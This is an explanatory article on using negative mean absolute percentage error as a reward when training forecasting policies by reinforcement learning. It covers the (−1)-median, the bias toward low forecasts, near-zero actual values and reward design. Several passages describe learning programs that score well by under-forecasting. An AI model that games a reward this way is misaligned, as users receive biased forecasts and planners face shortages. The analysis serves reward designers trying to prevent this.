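# Mean absolute percentage error as a reward for training forecasting policies

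## Percentage errors, rewards and forecasting policies

The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, is the average size of the errors in a set of forecasts, with each error expressed as a percentage of the value that occurred. Businesses have used it for decades to grade forecasts of sales, demand and costs. More recently, engineers have begun to train forecasting systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out answers, receives a numerical score for each one, and shifts towards answers that score well. MAPE with a minus sign in front is convenient as a score because managers already know the measure and smaller errors score higher, but it has two drawbacks. The forecast that scores best on average tends to lie below the mean of what might happen, and the penalty can become enormous when the value that occurred is close to zero.

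### Computing a percentage error

An actual, written *y*, is the value that occurred. A forecast, written *f*, is the number that someone issued beforehand, and the error is *f* − *y*, so that a positive error means a forecast that was too high. The absolute percentage error (APE) of one forecast is

$$\mathrm{APE} = \frac{|f-y|}{|y|}$$

and MAPE is the average of these over all the forecasts. Take a bakery that forecast one day's sales of four products:

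| Product | Actual | Forecast | Error | APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls | 200 | 180 | −20 | 10% |
| White loaves | 100 | 90 | −10 | 10% |
| Rye loaves | 50 | 60 | +10 | 20% |
| Cakes | 10 | 15 | +5 | 50% |

The four percentages add up to 90, so MAPE is 22.5%. The cake forecast was off by only five items, the smallest miss of the day, but it accounts for more than half of the total percentage error.

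Percentage errors make sense only on a scale with a true zero. A forecast of 12 °C on a day that reached 10 °C is off by 20%, but the same forecast in Fahrenheit, 53.6 against 50, is off by 7.2%. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) lists APE as a measure for strictly positive quantities only. These include most of the quantities businesses forecast, but not many of those that scientists and traders forecast.

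### Why people use it

MAPE has no units, so one figure can summarize errors across bread and cakes, or across large and small countries. In an example from Blue Yonder, a supply-chain software company, a policy meant for countries of every size may reasonably treat a 5% error on the United States' output (about 25 trillion dollars) as no worse than a 5% error on Tuvalu's (about 66 million dollars). MAPE can also be understood without training in statistics. *Time to Retire the MAPE* (Tichy, 2023) argues that it survives largely because managers and executives find it easy to understand, even though researchers and most practitioners have known its flaws for years.

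Gneiting collected four older surveys, in which the share of respondents who used absolute percentage error (APE) was 9% in 1982, 52% in 1995, 45% in 2006 and 44% in 2007. The surveys questioned different people, so the figures do not show a trend. In the last three, more respondents used APE than absolute error or squared error. Among academics, squared error was more common. Of the 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* that summarised accuracy with an average score, 21 used squared error and eight used APE.

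Although MAPE is easy to explain, people can still misreport it. Weller and Crone (2012), in *Supply Chain Forecasting*, surveyed 200 demand planners at manufacturing firms, who reported an average MAPE of around 40% for single items, one and three months ahead. Weller and Crone distrusted this average because some replies were so high that they suspected the respondents had given their accuracy instead of their error.

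### What a forecaster knows beforehand

A predictive distribution lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities, given what the forecaster knows when making the forecast. Suppose an ice-cream seller expects to sell 50 tubs tomorrow if it rains, 100 if it is cloudy and 200 if it is sunny, and the weather service puts the chances at 40%, 30% and 30%. The mean weights each outcome by its probability, which gives 0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 110 tubs. The median is the outcome at which the running total of probability, counted from the lowest outcome, passes one half. The total is 40% at 50 tubs and 70% at 100, so the median is 100 tubs.

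Gneiting thinks forecasts should be such distributions, but that people still need single numbers because a decision, a market rule or a reporting form requires one. The seller, for example, has to order a specific quantity of ice cream. Reducing the distribution to one number means choosing which feature of it to report, and the error measure determines that choice, even if nobody intended it to. The mean gives the best expected score under squared error and the median under absolute error, but under MAPE the best number for this seller is neither 110 nor 100.

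### Learning from a score

A policy is the rule a learning program uses to pick its output. In forecasting, the policy takes the available information *x*, such as past sales and the weather report, and assigns a probability to each possible forecast. The program then uses these probabilities to draw one forecast at random, called the sampled forecast. *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cazaux, Rudd and colleagues, 2026) sets up the task this way for stock returns. The program observes a window of history and issues a forecast. Once the actual outcome is known, the program receives a reward, a single number that is higher for better forecasts.

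One reward depends on luck. The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected reward, the average over everything that might have happened. If the ice-cream seller's reward is minus the percentage error, a forecast of 100 tubs earns −1 on a rainy day, 0 on a cloudy day and −0.5 on a sunny day, which makes an expected reward of −0.55. (A forecast of 50 has an expected reward of −0.375, an early sign of the pull towards low numbers.)

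The learning step compares each sampled forecast with a baseline. The difference is the advantage, *A* = *r* − *b*, where *r* is the reward and *b* the baseline, often the average reward of several forecasts for the same case. The program then adjusts the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(f \mid x)$$

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the sampled forecast and η is a small step size. In words, a positive advantage makes that forecast more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Say the actual is 100 and the policy has sampled forecasts of 80, 100, 120 and 150. Their rewards are −0.20, 0, −0.20 and −0.50, with an average of −0.225, and so the advantages are +0.025, +0.225, +0.025 and −0.275. The update pushes the policy firmly towards 100, slightly towards 80 and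 120, and away from 150. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes the same mechanism in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models that also divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards.

In supervised training, the usual way to build a forecasting model, the model outputs one number and the computer differentiates the error directly. For a positive actual *y*, the derivative of APE with respect to the forecast is +1/*y* if the forecast was too high and −1/*y* if it was too low. Every example therefore provides both the direction and the strength of the correction. A reward provides no direction, so the program has to estimate one by comparing samples, which makes reinforcement learning noisier. A team has little reason to use reinforcement learning if its model outputs a number and its only aim is a small percentage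 error.

Training with a reward is useful when the forecast error is hard to differentiate. A language model writes its forecast as text, and separate code then extracts the number. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) represents this step as a fixed parsing function from tokens to a number. Supervised training of such a model scores the tokens, so if the right answer is 200 and the model writes 199, every digit counts as wrong even though the forecast is off by only half a percent. A reward computed on the parsed number avoids that mismatch. It can also include outcomes that occur after the forecast, such as the cost of a plan based on it.

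### Three kinds of forecasting agent

The program that learns from rewards is called the agent, and in forecasting it can do different jobs. *Predicting demand in changing environments* (Neira Villar and Cano Lengua, 2025) reviewed 24 papers that applied reinforcement learning to demand. In eight of them the agent selected one of several existing forecasting models, in four it weighted such models, and in five it predicted demand itself. The rest used it for supporting tasks such as tuning settings. Since then, agents that are language models, which reason in words and then write down a forecast, have also become common.

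An agent that outputs numbers itself has the most freedom. In *RL-PaO* (2026), the agent estimates the maximum solar power that will be available at each step of the next day. An optimisation program uses these estimates to plan battery use and purchases from the grid, and the reward combines the plan's running cost with the squared error of the estimates. Cazaux and colleagues use rewards to adjust a transformer, a type of neural network, that has already had supervised training. Their general reward formula is minus an error, minus a penalty for breaking any further constraints the user has, but in their experiments they used an exponential of the squared error that stays between −1 and 1.

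Some agents select or weight forecasts made by other models. The agent in *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (Benziane, Lardeux and colleagues, 2026) looks at 35 days of demand for groceries or snacks, along with the outputs of six neural networks, and picks one of the six. The agent in *Time Series Embedding and Combination of Forecasts* (Medeiros and Pinto, 2025) chooses among 61 models from a forecasting competition, and its reward is the negative squared error. The reward closest to MAPE in this group is in *T2f* (Sousa and Henriques, 2026), whose agent sets weights for four types of model. Half of that reward is based on symmetric MAPE, which divides the error by the average of the forecast and the actual value, and the other half on a version that gives costlier errors more weight.

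An agent that selects among forecasting models cannot forecast lower than the lowest model, and neither can an agent that averages the models with non-negative weights that sum to one. A reward that favours low forecasts can therefore do less damage to these agents than to one that can output any number, although it can still train them to prefer whichever model tends to forecast low.

Time-R1 is a good example of a language-model forecasting policy. *Time Series Forecasting via Reasoning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained from a general model with seven billion parameters. The prompt describes the data and lists past values. The model writes out its reasoning and then, between two tags, a forecast of up to 96 future values. The reward depends on the forecast's accuracy, whether the tags are in place, whether the sequence is long enough, and whether the peaks and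 troughs fall where they should.

The three overlap. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REATS*, trained a small language model to reason about a series and then write a table of weights for existing forecasting models, so it both generates text and weights models. The language model in *Learning Evidence-Grounded Reasoning for Context-Aware Time Series Forecasting* (2026) receives a ready-made forecast and may keep it, in which case it must copy every value exactly. Its accuracy reward puts 90% of the weight on a normalised absolute error and 10% on a normalised squared error.

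### The negative-MAPE reward

For a forecast that covers *H* future values, the reward is

$$r(f,y) = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|f_h-y_h|}{|y_h|}$$

and for a single value the sum has one term. A perfect forecast earns 0, and the bakery's day earns −0.225. There is no lower limit. A forecast of zero earns exactly −1 whatever the actual turns out to be, provided that the actual is not itself zero.

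There is little direct evidence on how this reward performs. Zhou and colleagues tested MAPE in Time-R1 as one of four candidates for the accuracy part of the reward, using exchange rate, air quality and stock data. Squared error gave the best forecasts and absolute error came second, while MAPE brought limited gains, which they attribute to its instability when actual values are close to zero. Because this is one comparison in one agent, with the other parts of the reward still in place, most of the case for or against negative MAPE has to come from theory and from experiments with similar rewards.

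A designer considering mean absolute percentage error as a reward should first decide which number the policy should output, such as the mean or the median. Someone who adds up forecasts from many shops to plan a warehouse needs means, because the shops' means add up to the mean of the total, which is not generally true of medians. The designer also has to check whether any actual values are zero, close to zero or negative. Cazaux and colleagues forecast adjusted stock returns, which can be positive or negative, and a percentage of such a number means very little. The same is true of a series normalised by subtracting its mean, because the subtraction moves the zero point.

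The reward also depends on how the errors are averaged. The bakery's MAPE is 22.5%, but its total miss of 45 items is only 12.5% of the 360 it sold. A reward based on the second figure would give much less weight to errors on cakes. Writing the MAPE as 22.5 rather than 0.225 also multiplies every advantage by 100, unless the algorithm rescales them.

A language model sometimes writes an answer with no readable number, and the reward must cover that case too. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) tests a reward equal to minus the absolute error, in which an unreadable answer counts as an error of fixed size δ. Under that rule, a readable forecast that misses by more than δ earns less than an unreadable answer. Negative MAPE has the same problem. If an unreadable answer earns −1, it earns more than any forecast that is more than double the actual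 value.

If the reward has other parts, such as a cost or a format penalty, the designer needs to know how large the percentage term can get relative to them. A single case with an error of 3,000% contributes −30, which makes a format penalty of −1 negligible. Finally, any check of the trained policy needs to include at least one figure that keeps the sign of the error, because the average reward can climb steadily while the forecasts get lower.

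## Working out which forecast the reward asks for

Under negative MAPE, the ice-cream seller's best forecast is 50 tubs, which has an expected error of 37.5%, compared with 64.5% for the mean of 110. But 50 is the lowest of the three possible outcomes, and a seller who ordered that many would run out on six days in ten. Before training a policy, a designer can compare expected errors this way for any predictive distribution to find which forecast has the highest expected reward.

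### Two asymmetries

Hyndman (2025), in *Errors on Percentage Errors*, traces the complaint that MAPE is asymmetric back forty years to Scott Armstrong. The complaint can mean two things, depending on whether one holds the actual value or the forecast fixed.

Suppose the actual value is 100. Forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an error of 10%. But a forecast of sales or demand cannot sensibly go below zero, so a forecast that is too low has an error of at most 100%, while one that is too high has no such limit. A forecast of 300 has an error of 200%, and a forecast of 1,000 has an error of 900%.

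Now suppose the forecast is 100 and the actual varies. An actual of 50 gives an error of 100%, but an actual of 150, which is just as far away, gives only 33%. Even an actual of 1,000 gives only 90%. MAPE therefore penalizes forecasting 50 too many on a slow day more than forecasting 900 too few on a busy one.

Arguments about the measure have often mixed these up. An earlier version of Hyndman's article on R-bloggers repeats an example that Makridakis gave in 1993, in which a forecast of 100 for an actual of 150 has an error of 33% and a forecast of 150 for an actual of 100 has an error of 50%. The example changes both the forecast and the actual. Goodwin and Lawton pointed out in 1999 that for a given actual, forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount give the same percentage error. Hyndman admits that he and Anne Koehler stated the asymmetry the wrong way round in a 2006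 paper, probably because they thought of a forecast that is too high as a positive error, while their formula made it negative.

Minimising MAPE pulls the forecast below the median because MAPE divides the error by an actual that nobody knows when the forecast is made. The bias is usually explained by the 100% limit on the error of low forecasts. Kolassa, in *Shortcomings of the MAPE*, starts from that limit and concludes that minimising MAPE may produce forecasts that are too low. The limit cannot be the whole explanation, because absolute error has one too. If the actual is 100, a non-negative forecast can be at most 100 too low but any amount too high, yet the best forecast under absolute error is the median.

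### Deriving the optimal forecast

Let *p*(*y*) be the probability of each possible actual, and assume that all of them are positive. The expected APE of a forecast *f* is

$$J(f) = \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{|f-y|}{y}$$

Suppose the forecaster raises *f* by a small amount δ. The percentage error grows by δ/*y* for every outcome below *f* and shrinks by δ/*y* for every outcome above it. Weighting these changes by their probabilities gives the slope of the expected error:

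$$J'(f) = \sum_{y<f}\frac{p(y)}{y} \;-\; \sum_{y>f}\frac{p(y)}{y}$$

Each outcome therefore pulls the forecast towards itself with a force of *p*(*y*)/*y*, however far away the forecast is. An outcome of 200 pulls as hard on a forecast of 10 as on a forecast of 190. When two outcomes are equally likely and one is half as large as the other, the smaller one pulls twice as hard. The expected error is lowest where the total pull from outcomes below the forecast balances the total pull from outcomes above it.

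To find that point, divide each force by the sum of all the forces, so that they add up to one and form a new set of probabilities:

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)/y}{\sum_z p(z)/z}$$

The forces balance at the median of *q*, where half of the probability lies on each side. Gneiting calls this number the (−1)-median of the original distribution, after the power of *y* in the weight. For the ice-cream seller, the forces are 0.4/50 = 0.008, 0.3/100 = 0.003 and 0.3/200 = 0.0015. Dividing each by their sum gives 64%, 24% and 12%. The best forecast is 50, because the rainy-day outcome has more than half of the reweighted probability.

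For quantities that vary continuously, integrals replace the sums and the answer is the same. Gneiting proves a more general theorem. Multiplying any error measure by a weight that depends on the actual value has the same effect on the best forecast as keeping the original measure and multiplying the probabilities by that weight. The best forecast under absolute error is the median, and APE is absolute error with a weight of 1/*y*, so the best forecast under APE is the (−1)-median. The theorem applies only if the reweighted probabilities have a finite total, and they may not if values close to zero are too likely.

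*Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues, 2016) proves that the curve *J* is convex, so it has no false low points in which a learner could get stuck. It can, however, have a flat bottom. In the paper's example, the actual is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and every forecast from 1 to 2 has the same expected error of 40%. The mean and the median are both 2, but a forecast of 1 earns the same expected reward under MAPE as a forecast of 2.

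Because 1/*y* falls as *y* rises, the reweighting always moves probability towards lower outcomes. The (−1)-median is therefore never above the median, and *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) notes that it is sometimes much lower. The (−1)-median can, however, be above the mean. If a factory makes 100 units on nine days out of ten and 50 when a machine fails, its mean output is 95, but the MAPE-optimal forecast is 100. Sales, demand and costs more often have a long tail of high values, which puts the mean above the median, so the (−1)-median is below both.

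A policy that draws its forecasts at random cannot beat the (−1)-median either, since its expected reward is an average of the expected rewards of the forecasts it draws. The policy with the highest expected reward under negative MAPE therefore outputs the (−1)-median of the distribution its information implies. This is proved, but whether a particular training run learns this policy depends on the learning algorithm.

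### The same problem as a weighted regression

MAPE has the same effect in ordinary regression. De Myttenaere and colleagues show that minimising it over a set of *n* examples means solving

$$\min_g \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\,\big|g(x_i)-y_i\big|$$

where *g* is the forecasting model. This is regression on the absolute error, with each example weighted by one over its actual value. Any software for median regression that accepts a weight for each example can solve it.

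A team can therefore preview the reward's effect with little compute before training a policy. It can fit one model to its historical data with these weights, fit a second to forecast the mean, and compare their forecasts on data that neither model has seen. The average gap is a rough estimate of how far a policy with the same information would under-forecast if it optimized the reward well.

Weights in a regression usually change only which cases the model fits most closely. If a firm gives double weight to its large customers, a flexible enough model with enough data still forecasts the median for each customer. But weights of 1/*y* depend on the outcome. Among days that looked identical in advance, those that turn out slow get more weight than busy ones, so the weighted median is lower than the ordinary median.

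The shift also depends on uncertainty, since the reward lowers the forecast only to the extent that the policy does not know what will happen. If a policy could predict each actual exactly, negative MAPE would reward it for doing so. De Myttenaere and colleagues observe that a model with enough freedom to memorise its training data will reproduce every actual under either loss.

Many forecasting systems represent this uncertainty as a large set of simulated outcomes instead of a formula. West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, notes that weighting the simulated values is enough to find the optimum. Each value *y* gets a weight of 1/*y*, and the optimum is the value at which the running total of the weights, added from the smallest value up, first passes half of their sum. Suppose seven simulations of next week's sales come out at 40, 60, 80, 100, 130, 180 and 250. Their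 mean is 120 and their median is 100. The weights sum to 0.0814, and the first two, 1/40 and 1/60, sum to 0.0417, just over half, so the MAPE-optimal forecast is 60.

Statisticians who forecast retail sales openly choose their point forecast to suit the score. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018) computes one predictive distribution for an item's daily sales, then takes its median when the score is absolute error and its (−1)-median when the score is MAPE. A system that always reports the same summary of its distribution can't make this adjustment. TimesFM-3, a forecasting model Google released in August 2026, returns nine quantiles for each future step and uses the median as its point forecast (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026, *Foundation or Formula*). If a team used MAPE to compare those medians with the forecasts of a policy trained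 on negative MAPE, the policy could score better without having any more information about the future.

### Rolling a die

Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, use an ordinary die to demonstrate the problem. Each roll stands for one period's demand, so the actual is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and the mean is 3.5. The expected percentage errors follow from the definition:

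| Forecast | Expected APE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 3.5 (the mean) | 71% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 5 | 110% |
| 6 | 145% |

The best forecast for a roll of a fair six-sided die is 2. Absolute percentage error weights each face by its probability divided by its value, and the best forecast is the median under those weights. All six faces are equally likely, so their weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. Face 1 has 41% of the total weight, and faces 1 and 2 together have 61%, so the weighted median is 2. Over a hundred rolls, a forecaster who always says 2 will forecast a total of 200, when the expected total is 350.

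SAS's *tumbling dice* (2011), a blog post about the exercise, points out that forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 all have a lower MAPE than the unbiased forecast of 3.5. Forecasting 1, the lowest possible roll, gives a MAPE 12 percentage points lower than forecasting 3.5.

Kolassa attributes the bias to the die's high coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The die is symmetric, so the bias does not come from a long upper tail. Adding ten to every face lowers the coefficient of variation by raising the mean while leaving the spread unchanged. The outcomes then run from 11 to 16, with a mean of 13.5, and the MAPE-optimal forecast is 13. That is only 4% below the mean, compared with 43% for the original die.

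De Myttenaere and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They generated noisy data around a wavy curve, shifted the curve upwards by various amounts, and trained one model on absolute error and another on percentage error, with 1,000 points for training and 1,000 for testing. With a shift of 0.5, the model trained on percentage error had a test MAPE of 57%, against 72% for the other. When the data were far from zero, training on percentage error made almost no difference to the MAPE. With a shift of 10, the figures were 2.40% and 2.39%, and from 25 upwards they were identical to two decimal places. At shifts of 2.5 and 5, the model trained on absolute error had a slightly better MAPE.

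### How the gap grows with uncertainty

The gap has an exact formula when the quantity follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution is a common model for sales and prices because it allows only positive values and has a long upper tail. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. A small σ is close to the relative uncertainty, so σ = 0.2 means roughly 20% uncertainty.

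Write *u* for the logarithm of *y*. Multiplying the probabilities by 1/*y* is the same as multiplying the bell curve for *u* by *e*<sup>−*u*</sup>, and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{(u-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - u \;=\; -\frac{\big(u-(\mu-\sigma^2)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

The result is another bell curve of the same width, moved down by σ². Its median is μ − σ², so the MAPE-optimal forecast is exp(μ − σ²), which, as West notes, is also the distribution's mode, its single most likely value. The median of the original distribution is exp(μ) and its mean is exp(μ + σ²/2). Dividing the optimum by the mean gives

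$$\frac{\exp(\mu-\sigma^2)}{\exp(\mu+\sigma^2/2)} = \exp(-1.5\,\sigma^2)$$

One third of that exponent comes from the gap between the mean and the median, which a reward based on absolute error would also produce. The other two thirds come from dividing by the actual value. The table also gives the expected percentage errors of the optimal forecast and of forecasting the mean. For the optimal forecast, this error is 2Φ(σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

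| σ | Median ÷ mean | MAPE-optimal forecast ÷ mean | Expected APE of the optimal forecast | Expected APE of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.99% | 4.00% |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 15.9% | 16.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 38.3% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 68.3% | 197% |

In Kolassa's example, μ and σ both equal 1, so the mean is about 4.5, the median 2.7 and the MAPE-optimal forecast exactly 1.0. A policy that correctly forecast the mean would have almost three times the percentage error of one that forecast 1.0, which is less than a quarter of the mean.

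At σ = 0.05 the bias is less than half a percent, and adopting it lowers the MAPE by about a hundredth of a percentage point. If rewards vary from sample to sample, a learner might never detect an advantage that small. At σ = 0.2 the optimal forecast is 6% too low, but the MAPE still improves by only 0.7 percentage points. Someone who watched only the MAPE would probably not notice that change, but the staff of a warehouse that stocked 6% too little all year would notice the shortage.

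The bias also varies across a single policy's forecasts, because the policy is less certain about some cases than others. Suppose two products each sell 100 units on average, one with σ = 0.2 and the other with σ = 1. The MAPE-optimal forecasts are 94 and 22, and a planner who used them to divide shelf space would give the first product more than four times as much as the second.

Something similar happens in a forecast that covers many steps, since the distant future is usually harder to predict. If σ is 0.1 at the first step and grows with the square root of the number of steps, it reaches 0.2 at step 4 and 0.5 at step 25. For a series whose mean stays at 100, the MAPE-optimal forecasts at those steps would be about 99, 94 and 69. This decline would come entirely from the reward, and better information about the distant steps would make it shallower.

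### Forecasters who respond to the score

*Mean absolute percentage error and bias in economic forecasting* (McKenzie, 2011) sets out a simple theoretical model in which professional forecasters bias their predictions downwards because their losses depend on the absolute percentage error. The argument requires only that forecasters understand how they will be judged. It does not measure how often real forecasters do this.

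Jose (2017), in *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation*, covers two families of measures. Those that divide by the actual value, such as MAPE, can reward pessimism (forecasts below the mean or the median), while those that divide by the forecast can reward optimism. In Gneiting's terms, dividing by the forecast instead of the actual value changes the weight from 1/*y* to *y*, so high outcomes count most and the best forecast for a die roll rises from 2 to 5.

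Jose illustrates this with analysts' stock-price forecasts from a Thomson Reuters database, comparing several ways of combining them into one forecast. Methods that always give a lower forecast than the mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors, while those that always give a higher one ranked higher on measures that divide by the forecast. The choice of measure can therefore determine which method ranks best. In *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, Tofallis makes the same objection to using MAPE to choose between methods.

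Kolassa and Martin warn against using MAPE to reward accurate forecasts. SAS explains that forecasters whose only objective is a low MAPE, and who can do the mathematics, will deliberately forecast too low, which may cause chronic shortages and poor service. A human forecaster might refuse to do this out of professional pride or because a colleague in the warehouse complains. Nothing similar restrains a learning program unless the designer builds it into the reward. The program does not need to do the mathematics either, since trying out forecasts and repeating those that score well also leads to low forecasts.

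To avoid confusion between forecasters and their judges, Gneiting recommends stating in advance either the scoring function or the feature of the distribution that the forecaster should report. A reward does the first automatically. If the designer wants the mean but trains with negative MAPE, the policy learns from the score, and asking for the expected value in a language model's prompt does not change which forecast gets the highest reward.

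### Adding up forecasts

Like medians, the MAPE-optimal forecasts for separate shops generally do not add up to the MAPE-optimal forecast for the shops' total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs* (2022) works through an example with two series that follow the same skewed gamma distribution, with a mean of 2. These could be weekly sales, in thousands of units, at two shops that each sell 2,000 units a week on average.

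The MAPE-optimal forecast for each shop is 0.693, about a third of its mean, and the two forecasts add up to 1.386. If the shops' sales are independent, the MAPE-optimal forecast for their total is 2.674, almost twice that sum, and the mean of the total is 4. The forecast for the total is proportionally closer to its mean because a bad week at one shop often coincides with a better week at the other, so the total is less uncertain relative to its mean than either shop's sales.

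The size of the gap depends on how the shops' sales move together. With a correlation of about 0.78, highs and lows cancel out less, and the optimal forecast for the total falls to 1.667. With a correlation of about −0.66, it rises to 3.556. The shop forecasts add up to 1.386 in all three cases because each depends only on its own shop's distribution. A policy that forecasts each shop separately, with negative MAPE on each as its reward, gets no extra reward for learning how the shops are related.

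West shows how a planner can minimise the expected percentage error while making the forecasts add up to a fixed total. Each forecast is then a different percentile of its reweighted distribution, chosen to meet the total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs* accepts that this is possible but says that wanting it "illustrates a deep confusion about what we want". The criticism is fair if the total determines a real decision, such as how many lorries to hire, because the planner then needs a good forecast of the total, and percentage errors at individual shops are a poor guide to its accuracy.

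### When the bias is small or the target is right

MAPE can still be useful when the relative uncertainty is small. For a lognormal quantity, the shortfall is roughly 1.5 times the square of the relative uncertainty, so it shrinks quickly as forecasts improve. It is about 6% when the uncertainty is 20%, 1.5% when it is 10% and 0.4% when it is 5%. For example, total electricity demand across a large region is usually predictable enough a day ahead for the bias to matter little. De Myttenaere and colleagues mention an electricity consumption forecasting contest that used MAPE, and they recommend the measure for quantities that are positive by design and stay well away from zero.

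Stock prices over short periods are another favourable case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (2026) trained price predictors with several loss functions and found that those trained with MAPE became less skewed as prices rose over the years. Squared error had given too little weight to periods when prices were low. The model trained with MAPE had an average error of about 0.9% on its validation data. If the uncertainty is about that large and roughly lognormal, the MAPE-optimal forecast is only about 0.02% below the mean, a small bias to accept in return for weighting periods of low and high prices more evenly.

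Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios, in *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling*, show the same advantage with an artificial signal that has occasional tall peaks. One set of estimates follows the whole signal with some noise. The other matches the peaks perfectly but is flat between them. The flat version has the lower squared error, 0.107 against 0.215, but the noisy version has the lower MAPE, 11.3% against 19.9%. Someone who cares about the small movements should prefer the noisy version. The paper also lists lost accuracy at large values among MAPE's faults, which may matter more to someone who has to plan for the peaks.

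MAPE can also be the right target when the bias is large, if the real cost of an error is proportional to its percentage of the actual. For example, a contract might fine a supplier by the percentage error of its forecasts, in which case the (−1)-median is the forecast that minimises the fines. De Myttenaere and colleagues suggest finance as a natural use, because people often measure gains and losses in relative terms. But an investor usually measures a gain against the price paid, which is known when the forecast is made. Dividing the error by a known price changes how much each case counts, but the best forecast is still the median. The best forecast falls below the median only when the error is divided by the later price, which is still unknown.

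In Kolassa's experience, people who use forecasts usually want them to be right on average, which means they want the mean. A designer who is unsure can ask whether missing by 20 units would matter half as much if the actual were twice as large. It would not for the ice-cream seller, because throwing away 20 unsold tubs costs the same whether the shop sold 50 or 100 that day.

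## Checking for actual values at or near zero

Suppose a solar farm produces 100 kWh in each of nine hours, and the forecast for each hour misses by 10 kWh. In the tenth hour, at dusk, the farm produces 0.01 kWh against a forecast of 1 kWh. The first nine errors are 10% each, and the tenth is 0.99/0.01, or 9,900%, although it is the smallest miss in kWh. The MAPE is 999%, and the dusk hour accounts for more than 99% of it.

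Perfect forecasts for all nine daylight hours would lower the MAPE only to 990%. Cutting just the dusk forecast from 1 kWh to 0.5 kWh would lower the MAPE to 499%. A meter reading of 0.02 kWh at dusk instead of 0.01 kWh would also lower it to 499%, with no change to any forecast.

### When the expected error is infinite

MAPE is finite for any data set without exact zeros, but the expected error, which training tries to reduce, may be infinite. De Myttenaere and colleagues prove that the expected error is finite for every forecast only if the actual value is never exactly zero and 1/|*y*| has a finite average. If either condition fails, every forecast except zero has an infinite expected error. A forecast of zero has an error of 100% whatever the actual value is (the proof counts 0/0 as 100%), so in that case zero is the best forecast.

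To check the second condition, they cut the range from 0 to 1 into slices at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, multiply the probability of each slice by *k*, which is roughly the value of 1/*y* there, and add up the results:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,P\!\left(\tfrac{1}{k+1} < y \le \tfrac{1}{k}\right) < \infty$$

The same condition must also hold for negative actuals. If the probability of an actual between 0 and ε is ε, the terms are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the probability is ε², the terms shrink roughly as 2/*k*² and the sum is finite. Roughly speaking, the sum is finite only if the probability of an actual within ε of zero shrinks faster than ε.

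The paper's example, a quantity equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, fails the test. The exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, also fails, because its probability of a value between 0 and a small ε is about ε divided by the mean. A policy rewarded with negative MAPE for forecasting such waiting times would earn the most by always forecasting zero minutes, whatever the average wait. The lognormal distribution passes, because its probability of a value between 0 and ε shrinks faster than any power of ε as ε approaches 0.

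When the expected error is infinite, the average error in a sample never settles. For example, the smallest of *n* draws from an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 is about 100/*n*. With 10,000 draws, it is about 0.01, so a forecast of 100 has an error of about 1,000,000%, which adds about 100 percentage points to the MAPE. With a million draws, the smallest is about 0.0001 and still adds about 100 points. The second smallest typically adds about half as much and the third about a third, so collecting more data makes the MAPE larger.

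The condition applies to the predictive distribution for each case. A histogram of the whole data set can look exponential even when every value is predictable. sktin (2025), a GitHub user, built such a data set in *Behavior of the MAPE objective when the target follows an exponential distribution*, with 10,000 values between about 1 and 132,000, each determined exactly by the inputs. sktin trained three models on it with LightGBM, a library that builds models from decision trees. The model trained on the absolute error of the logarithm had a MAPE of about 33%, the one trained on absolute error with weights of 1/*y* about 59%, and the one that used LightGBM's own MAPE option about 79%. The last two minimise the same quantity in theory, so the gap must come from how the software fits the trees. The weights vary by a factor of 125,000, which may leave much of the data with almost no influence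 on the fit.

### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset value. Each value is the square of a normally distributed number whose variance changes from day to day. The values are always positive, with a long-run mean of 1, but many are tiny. The chance of a value below ε shrinks only as the square root of ε, more slowly than in the exponential distribution.

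One forecaster had access to the process and forecast the true mean for each day. Each of the others gave the same number every day. The percentage errors below are multiples of the actual value, so 1.00 means 100%.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| True mean for the day | 5.07 | 2.58 × 10⁵ |
| Always 5 | 22.73 | 13.96 × 10⁵ |
| Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.14 × 10⁵ |
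| Always 10⁻¹⁰ | – | 1.00 |

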